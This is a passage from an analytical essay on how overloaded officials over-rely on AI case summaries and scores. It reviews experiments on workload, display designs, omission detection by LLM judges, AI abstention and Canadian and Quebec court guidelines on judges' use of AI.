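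The researchers counted a decision as a departure from the tool if the agency investigated a referral that scored below 15 out of 20 or closed one that scored 15 or more. Departures made up 36% of decisions and were most common when the agency had unusually few or unusually many open cases. When it had few, workers investigated more low-scoring referrals, and when it had many, they closed more high-scoring ones.

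With other factors held constant, the odds of an investigation were about 24% lower for every 100 additional open cases. Workers seem to have considered whether the agency could cope with another investigation, which the score ignores. If overloaded workers simply deferred to the score, they should have departed from it less often as the number of open cases grew.

The rise in departures at high workloads is less certain than the paper suggests. With *x* as the number of open cases in tens, the part of the fitted model that depends on them is

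$$-0.128x + 0.0003x^2$$

The curve reaches its lowest point at about 2,130 open cases, and the busiest day in the data had 2,129. By the published figures, then, departures fall across the whole range and never rise. Rounding could explain this, because a slightly larger second coefficient would move the lowest point to about 1,830, just below the average caseload. Readers can't tell how strong any rise is unless the paper gives more decimal places or the departure rate at each level of workload.

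The study also measured load by the number of open cases, which has little to do with reading. Open cases belong mostly to other employees, who work with families after an investigation. The screeners received an average of fewer than three referrals each per day. The number of referrals that arrived on a given day, which is closer to time pressure on the screener, had no detectable effect on departures, and neither did the number of active investigations.

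These workloads were not assigned at random, so something else could have changed both the workload and the right decisions. For example, a frightening news story could bring in many reports that are less serious than usual. The researchers controlled for the type of allegation, the score, the season and many other factors, but they describe their causal analysis as unfinished. Closing a high-scoring referral because investigators are busy may keep the system running but still leave a child in danger.

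### When people should defer more

If the caseworker relies more on the score when the file is long, she may be right to do so. Her own judgment gets worse when she has time to read only part of the file, so the score deserves more weight if it is still as accurate as before.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that her estimate and the score are both right on average and that their errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination gives the score a weight of

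$$w = \frac{s_{\text{own}}^2}{s_{\text{own}}^2 + s_{\text{score}}^2}$$

where each *s* is the typical size of the error. If both are usually off by about 20 percentage points, the best weight is 0.5. If a long file doubles her error to 40 points and leaves the score's at 20, the best weight rises to 0.8. A caseworker who moves from 0.5 to 0.65 is then deferring more than she used to and still less than she should.

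The result depends on whether the long file also affects the score. If the score's typical error doubles too, the best weight stays at 0.5, and 0.65 is too high. This could easily happen with a generated summary, because the model has to leave more out to fit a longer file into the same four lines.

One experiment suggests that people may not raise their reliance enough when a task gets harder. In *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), 127 people did a signal-detection task, judging from noisy evidence whether a signal was present, both with and without an automated aid. The difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid varied between participants. The researchers compared each person's accuracy with what they could have achieved by making the best possible use of the aid.

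Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found that people always fell short, most of all when the task was hardest and when the aid was most reliable. This substantially reduced their accuracy. The researchers conclude that people failed to depend on the aid more as it became more useful.

This could happen even if people used the aid no less in hard tasks, because someone who gives it the same modest attention throughout will lose more accuracy where it would help more. People who use an aid too little on average can also still rely too much on particular wrong answers. Most of the prescribing students, for example, followed wrong alerts, but about 8% of the time they also overrode a correct warning and prescribed the dangerous medicine.

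Even if busy officials agreed with an algorithm more often, that would not show that they rely on it too much. In the Colorado child-protection trial, the score helped most in complicated referrals.

### A direct test of file length

The studies of load discussed so far did not give people the same case with both a short file and a long one, so the claim that a longer file makes people rely more on its summary rests mostly on indirect evidence. The studies using hard mazes and a fast-moving line of customers provide some support, but the prescribing experiment, which came closest to varying file length, provides none.

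A direct test would start with real cases that experts have already decided without time pressure. Each case would have a short and a long version of its file, perhaps 20 pages and 180, with the same important facts. The extra pages would be material found in real files, such as covering letters, duplicate forms and records of appointments. Experts would need to confirm that these pages do not change the right answer. Otherwise the longer file would also present a different case, as it did for the medical students.

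Officials would then decide cases with no summary, with a good summary, or with one that omits a decisive fact. As in the prescribing experiment, the important comparison would be how many more errors the faulty summary causes when the file is long than when it is short. The cases without a summary are essential because people may miss the decisive fact in 180 pages even without an algorithm's influence. The cases with a good summary would show how much it helps officials, and whether that benefit also grows with the length of the file.

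The experiment should vary time separately from file length. Some officials would get the same time for either file, and others would get time in proportion to its length. If overreliance rose with the longer file only in the first group, the cause would be the deadline rather than the number of pages, and an agency could address it by giving officials more time for long cases. If it rose in both groups, extra time alone would not be enough. A third group could decide the same cases with a visible backlog, which would separate the pressure of a single deadline from that of other people waiting.

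Such an experiment would have to be large. If error rates were similar to those of the medical students, detecting a ten-point effect of length would take roughly 670 decisions in each of the four main conditions, or about 135 officials in total deciding 20 cases each. Keeping faulty summaries rare would require several times as many decisions. If a quarter of the summaries omitted something decisive, officials would soon learn to distrust them all, unlike in an office where most summaries are fine.

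## Display designs meant to reduce overreliance

An agency that cannot shorten its case files or give officials more time can still change what they see on the screen. In the rule for when reading is worthwhile, a link from a sentence in the summary to its source lowers *c*, the time and effort of reading. A warning about mistakes raises the reader's estimate of *p*, the chance that the summary is wrong. A compulsory wait before the summary appears also lowers *c*, because the official loses that time whether she reads or not. Most tests of these designs have used short tasks, so their results may not apply to a 180-page file.

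### Less condensed scores

A recruiter who sees an overall score of 70% may look no further, but separate ratings for education and personality might make her wonder what those ratings are based on. *Check the box!* (2023), by researchers at the University of Graz in Austria, tested this idea with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters.

Participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The first page of a dashboard listed the applicants with a few keywords from their CVs and a rating of how well each suited the job. Some participants saw the rating as a single percentage, and the others saw three scores out of five, for education, abilities and personality. Clicking on an applicant opened fuller pages about their background and, beyond those, a transcript of their answers to a chatbot's questions.

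The researchers built three mistakes into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognize an academic title. Participants could discover the mistakes only by leaving the first page.

The instructions also differed among three groups. One group read only a description of the dashboard. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

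| Average number of correct choices out of five | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating on the first page** | | |
| Single percentage | 4.17 | 4.26 |
| Three separate scores | 4.28 | 4.43 |
| **Instructions** | | |
| Description only | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

Chance could easily explain all the differences in the table. The only clear effect of the single percentage was that people spent less time on the first page. They spent 106 seconds on it for the first job and 63 for the second, compared with 181 and 106 for people who saw three scores. Both groups explored the deeper pages about equally, so the shorter time probably just means that one number is quicker to read than three.

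The paper's abstract nevertheless recommends condensing data less to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. The results don't support that advice, but they don't show that condensing is harmless either. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for the effect on choices is about 0.3 applicants either way.

The task was also easy. If both overrated applicants ranked in the dashboard's top five, someone who accepted the top five would have made at most three correct choices. Participants averaged more than four, so most of them must have looked further, which left few mistakes for a better display to prevent. A recruiter with 300 applications and no spare time might behave differently.

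### Warnings and reminders

The warning about errors led to more checking, but only four of the 18 measures of checking clearly differed. For the first job, people who read the warning opened an average of 15 of the most detailed background pages, compared with eight for people who read only the description. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on the chatbot transcripts, compared with 15 seconds for the other group. In the published figures, the warned group spent about half as long as the other group on applicants' overview pages for the first job, although this looks like a misprint.

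People given the warning checked more, but the extra checking did not clearly improve their choices. They still rated their own decisions higher than people without the warning did (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72). An agency that judged the warning by staff's ratings of their own decisions would therefore have overestimated its benefit. People who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, whatever their instructions, but this may be because conscientious people both check more and choose better.

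The reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on checking or choices. This conflicts with an earlier flight-simulator experiment, described in *Check the box!*, in which people relied less on automation when they were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. Students in a laboratory may already feel that someone is evaluating them, so a reminder may add little. Other research suggests that people do better when they must justify how they decide than when they must answer for the outcome.

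A reminder also does not change the consequences of a mistake for the reader. Home Office officials are told to read all the evidence, an instruction similar to the one these students received. If the result applies to officials, the instruction alone may not make them read more, but they might read more if appeals sent bad decisions back to the person who made them.

Adding a second person may not help much. In another flight simulation, crews were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone, although participants did better if they had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify. Having to agree aloud in the Colorado team meetings may therefore be a weaker safeguard against overreliance than it seemed.

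Letting people experience errors may work better than warning them. In several experiments on industrial process control, people who had encountered errors in training later checked the system more or relied on it less. *Check the box!* suggests planting errors in a working system and pointing out the ones that people miss. An agency that did this would learn how often its staff notice a bad summary, which the Home Office cannot learn from its feedback inbox. But the agency would have to intercept every planted error before it affected a real person. Some staff might also start to ignore good summaries, as a few of the Boston physicians did after spotting small inaccuracies.

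### Links from the summary to the file

If each statement in a summary links to its source in the file, a reader can quickly check whether the statement is correct. The benefits caseworker could click on the sentence about the warehouse job and, within seconds, see the letter it came from.

There is little evidence that links by themselves reduce overreliance. In the Duke University trial, everyone who used the search tool Scout had links, so the trial can't show what the links contributed. The physicians in the Norwegian trial followed only about three links per patient, so they presumably accepted most of the summaries' content without checking it.

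Links may also reassure people who never click on them. In the experiment with 46 physicians, an apparently supportive source made participants much less likely to resist wrong advice. Officials who treat a citation as a sign that someone has already checked the statement could rely more on errors that following the link would expose. A fair test would give people the same summaries with and without links, and include some links to passages that do not support the summary.

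Links can't lead to a letter that the summary ignores, but a file viewer could show the omission by shading every passage the summary used. The employer's letter on page 140 would then be unshaded, but so would dozens of covering letters and duplicate forms. To be useful, the display would also need to identify which unshaded pages matter.

### Detecting missing information

One way to find those pages is to have a second AI model, known as an "LLM judge", compare the summary with the file. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well LLM judges spot different kinds of mistake in notes of medical consultations, which condense a transcript much as the Home Office's tool condenses an asylum interview.

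Fox and colleagues needed notes with a known gap. They could not treat clinicians' own notes as complete, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the transcript, most often by leaving something out. So they listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the note to match the list. They then made flawed copies, each missing one fact or containing one added or altered statement. Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note.

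Across eight designs, AI checkers scored the flawed copy lower than the intact note 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would be right half the time.

The model probably misses omissions more often than false statements because it can check a false statement against the transcript, but a missing fact leaves nothing in the note to check. Fox and colleagues tried rewording the request, taking votes among repeated answers and tuning the prompt automatically, but none of these produced a usable detector. Physicians do not seem to have this weakness. In a separate study, physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

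The checkers improved when they had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This replaces a vague question about whether anything is missing with specific questions about whether each fact is present. A version that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version that used a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

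These rates make a flag much more informative than the lack of one. Let *g* be the share of summaries with an important gap, *h* the share of those that the checker flags, and *f* the share of complete summaries that it flags by mistake. If the checker flags nothing, the chance of a gap is

$$\frac{g(1-h)}{g(1-h) + (1-g)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 30% of summaries have an important gap. A summary flagged by the cheaper version of the checker has about a 72% chance of having a real gap, which is high enough to justify looking at the file. But if the checker flags nothing, the chance only falls from 30% to 22%. Displaying "no missing information found" or a green tick would therefore encourage officials to skip the file on very weak evidence.

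Performance in an office may differ, because the cut-offs that Fox and colleagues chose on their test notes did not work on notes from commercial products. After recalibration, the cheaper version still beat the ordinary checkers on those notes. Neither version worked when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. In one example, the examination record lacked a critical finding, but the doctor's conclusion still referred to it.

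*OmitEHR* is a program that detects omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays. Its developers labeled each sentence in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions by whether the clinician's own summary reflected it, then trained the program to predict which sentences a clinician would cover. For a new patient, the program picks the 100 sentences it rates most important, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. The program then shows the clinician any that are missing.

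Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked suggestions from the learned version of the program for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. When a language model judged the importance of the sentences instead, at least one clinician confirmed 83 suggestions and both confirmed 17. The learned version took less than 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary.

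A clinician would have to read ten extra sentences, including about four that neither reviewer thought important. That is little reading compared with the whole record, which averages about 580 sentences per admission. But the review did not measure how many omissions the program missed. The clinicians also saw an AI-written explanation of each suggestion's context, which may have influenced them. The review included no decoys to test how readily they confirmed a plausible sentence.

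A program trained on old summaries also learns the habits of the people who wrote them, so if clinicians rarely recorded a certain kind of social problem, the program will tend to rank it low. Training also requires thousands of summaries written by people, which hospitals have but a benefits office may not. Even if the office has enough, an employer's letter about nine days in a warehouse may not resemble anything in them.

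### Describing the situation without recommending a decision

A display can describe a situation and leave the decision to the reader, an idea with a long history in aviation. In a simulator experiment published in 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. One group's display described the icing, another's told them how to respond, and a third group had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those without one, and pilots given commands did worst.

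A display that shows the system's estimate of where the ice is gives a pilot more to compare with the aircraft's handling than a bare command does. Similarly, a caseworker can check the statement that a claimant "returned to work in March" against a later medical letter more easily than she can check a score of 70%.

But a descriptive display does little to help readers with the facts it omits, such as how soon the benefits claimant gave up his job. It might help to also show what information is missing, for example that the summary includes no evidence about the job after March.

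In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) compared summaries of the main point, or "gist", with summaries that kept the details. In two experiments with 54 participants each, people chose between two options by uncovering facts one at a time. They could write notes and ask an AI assistant to summarize them, and the assistant then asked about their priorities or what they still needed to know. In some rounds, further facts became steadily less useful, so it was fairly clear when to stop searching. In others, their usefulness dipped and recovered, or followed no pattern.

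People chose more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant than without feedback, especially when it was hard to tell whether further searching would be useful. Gist summaries helped people combine their findings more efficiently. They may also have helped people avoid unnecessary searching, although the evidence for this is weak. Detailed summaries led people to explore more. An agency might therefore prefer detailed summaries if it worries that its officials stop reading too soon, or gist summaries if its files contain many duplicates.

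The order of work in this experiment may matter more than the form of the summary. The assistant condensed notes that participants had written themselves, so it could not replace reading. A caseworker could likewise mark passages as she reads and have the system condense only those. This would save her less time than a summary of an unread file, but she would be better able to notice if the summary left something out.

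Officials could also question a system about the file instead of reading a fixed summary. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI chat assistant with a graphical dashboard in a manufacturing setting. They assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to use one or the other for three increasingly complex tasks. Participants found the assistant less mentally demanding overall and finished the easier tasks faster with it, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither display consistently led to more accurate decisions, and participants did not favor the assistant as the only basis for later decisions.

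Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, partly because a dashboard keeps several pieces of information in view while a conversation presents them one after another. A chat assistant also depends on the user to ask the right question. The benefits caseworker cannot ask about a letter she has never heard of. She could ask whether the man kept his job, which might well bring up page 140, but she has little reason to if the summary seems to have answered that already.

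### Making people think before they see the advice

Some designs deliberately interrupt the habit of accepting advice. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions, a term from medical decision-making. The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think*, which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published in 2021. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a way to reduce the carbohydrates. One design had participants choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

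Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a tool that relied on them might do the least for the staff who most need help.

People may not always dislike deciding first. *Check the box!* cites a 2021 hiring experiment in which people who saw an automated ranking before looking at the applicants felt less capable and less satisfied with their decisions than people who saw it afterward. Participants in the meals experiment may have objected to the extra steps rather than to forming their own view.

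Deciding a benefits claim requires reading the file, whereas a question about a meal needs only a moment's thought. A forcing function does not guarantee that the caseworker will read the file. If the screen demands an initial estimate, she could type 50% without opening anything, and she could answer email during a one-minute delay. If the summary appears only on request, a busy official will probably request it straight away.

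The step would be harder to bypass if it required consulting the file. Before showing the summary, the system could prompt the caseworker for the page that best supports the claim and the page that most weakens it. She would then have to look for contrary evidence, which is closer to what Bennett wanted when he proposed that judges write down a tentative sentence. This would take longer than typing a number, and she might still pick the first unfavorable page she found.

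### Systems that sometimes withhold advice

A system can instead abstain, withholding its advice when that advice is likely to be poor. Suppose a system is right in 95% of easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and in 70% of hard ones. If it always answers, it is right 90% of the time. If it abstains in the hard cases, its remaining answers are right 95% of the time, and officials know which cases need a full reading.

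By lowering the error rate, abstention may also weaken the incentive to check. Take the earlier example in which reading catches 80% of errors, an error costs 1,000 and reading costs a busy caseworker 60. When 10% of answers are wrong, reading is worth 80, so she reads. When abstention cuts the rate to 5%, reading is worth only 40, so she stops. In the easy cases, the share of answers with uncaught errors would then rise from 1% to 5%. She would save a lot of time that she could spend on the hard cases, but the agency should not assume that she will keep checking as before.

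When an AI sometimes abstains from giving advice, people may treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, ran a preregistered experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants every time and sometimes abstained for others. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, as is also true of many officials.

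People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes abstained, while others tended to accept less. The difference seems to come from mental effort. People with a confident opinion have to reconcile it with each piece of advice, so abstention reduces their effort, while people without one have to decide alone when the AI abstains. The self-described experts also accepted less advice over time when it came with every decision, and abstention reduced this decline.

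The experiment does not show whether abstention reduces overreliance. The advice was always appropriate, so accepting it was never a mistake, and the AI abstained at random rather than when its confidence was low. Users of a real system might trust the remaining advice more, because the system would withhold advice when its confidence was low. People who considered themselves experts seem to have made more accurate decisions with abstention, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

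Abstention is harder to apply to generated summaries than to scores. The system must detect when its output is likely to be bad, and AI models are poor at detecting what a summary has left out. It may be more practical for the system to abstain on particular points. For instance, it could refer the caseworker to the file whenever two documents disagree about whether someone is working, though the model must still have found both documents.

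### The objection that busy people have no time for this

Most of these designs add work for people who rely on summaries because they are already overloaded. A Disclosure and Barring Service caseworker handles roughly 75 referrals a month, so an extra five minutes on each would add more than six hours. If the agency does not allow for those hours, staff may make up the time by reading less of the file or clicking through the new steps without thinking.

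Evidence from medicine supports this concern. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two of them, the radiologists stopped using the AI's results because they found it too demanding to reconcile them with their own. In other research, clinicians accepted fewer recommendations when a system produced many of them. Users could similarly ignore a long list of possible omissions, even if half of them matter.

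One reply is that officials can use some of the time a summary saves to check it. Officials in the Home Office pilot reported saving an average of 23 minutes per interview transcript. If they spent five of those minutes checking the source of each important statement and looking for omissions, they would still save 18. This works only if managers do not raise targets enough to use up the full 23 minutes, as they may be tempted to do when an agency has bought the tool to clear a backlog.

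Some steps also replace work instead of adding to it. An asylum official who has to read the whole transcript anyway loses little by noting a provisional view before opening the summary, though she can't use the summary to find her way through the transcript.

Agencies could also reserve the more demanding steps for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. An asylum office, for example, might require officials to check the sources before a refusal but not before a grant. However, the extra work would give officials a reason to prefer the decision that requires less of it. Requiring a full check in a random tenth of cases avoids this incentive, because officials cannot influence the selection. It would directly protect only a tenth of claimants, but the agency would learn how often summaries mislead officials and whether the other cases need more attention.

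Random checks also help officials learn how often the summaries are wrong. If serious omissions are common, a caseworker who has to open every tenth file will eventually find one and can adjust how much she trusts the other summaries.

### Rules about how judges may use AI

Courts have mostly relied on rules rather than displays. In Canada, for example, Felsky and Eltis (2024) prepared *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* for the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges. The preamble to the first edition forbids judges to delegate their decisions.

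The council published a second edition on October 20, 2026. Its emphasis has shifted from raising awareness of risks to encouraging judges to use AI in ways that fit judicial principles, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

Individual judges will not usually have to disclose that they used an AI tool, just as they don't disclose help from a law clerk or a spell checker. Courts, however, have to be open about which tools they use and how, and should be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved a tool and what safeguards apply. A party may therefore know that a court has a certain tool without knowing whether the judge used it on their case. That would put them in a similar position to British asylum claimants, who do not see the summaries of their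 own interviews.

Quebec's courts are stricter. They issued joint guidelines in September 2026, after a newspaper reported in March that a judge's decision had cited nonexistent cases. Under the guidelines, judging is a fundamentally human responsibility, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, explains that judges may use generative AI to edit text they have written, to do administrative work, and to find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyze facts, assess evidence or credibility, or write their reasons.

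Summarizing the evidence could count as either finding information or analyzing it. A tool that lists every mention of a knife in a trial transcript is finding information, but one that writes a one-page account of the attack selects which facts to include, and that is hard to distinguish from analyzing them. The barristers who criticized the Home Office's summaries drew a similar distinction when they suggested an index of the interview instead.

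Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports lawyer Dmitry Shniger's objection that the guidelines list prohibitions without telling judges how to use AI properly. The objection has some force, because a judge with a long file and little time needs to know what kind of help is acceptable, but a clear prohibition is at least easier to follow than general advice to be careful.

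Canadian guidance is more specific about summaries of earlier court decisions. These summaries carry less risk because the full decision is usually public and other lawyers can check it. *Overview of Artificial Intelligence Common Legal Research Tools*, on the website of the federal office that supports judges, advises users of one research tool to compare its AI summaries with the full text. Doing this thoroughly every time would use up most of the time the summaries save.

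A rule at one Canadian court may be easier to accept. According to a survey by Canadian Lawyer, law clerks there can use the AI summaries on the legal database CanLII to navigate a case, but they can't cite the summaries directly. Before using a point in their work, they have to find it in the decision itself.

The benefits office could adopt the same rule and require decision letters to cite pages of the file, never the summary. The caseworker would have to open the letter about the warehouse job before relying on it to refuse the claim. If she wondered after reading it how long the job had lasted, she might search the file for the employer's name and find page 140.
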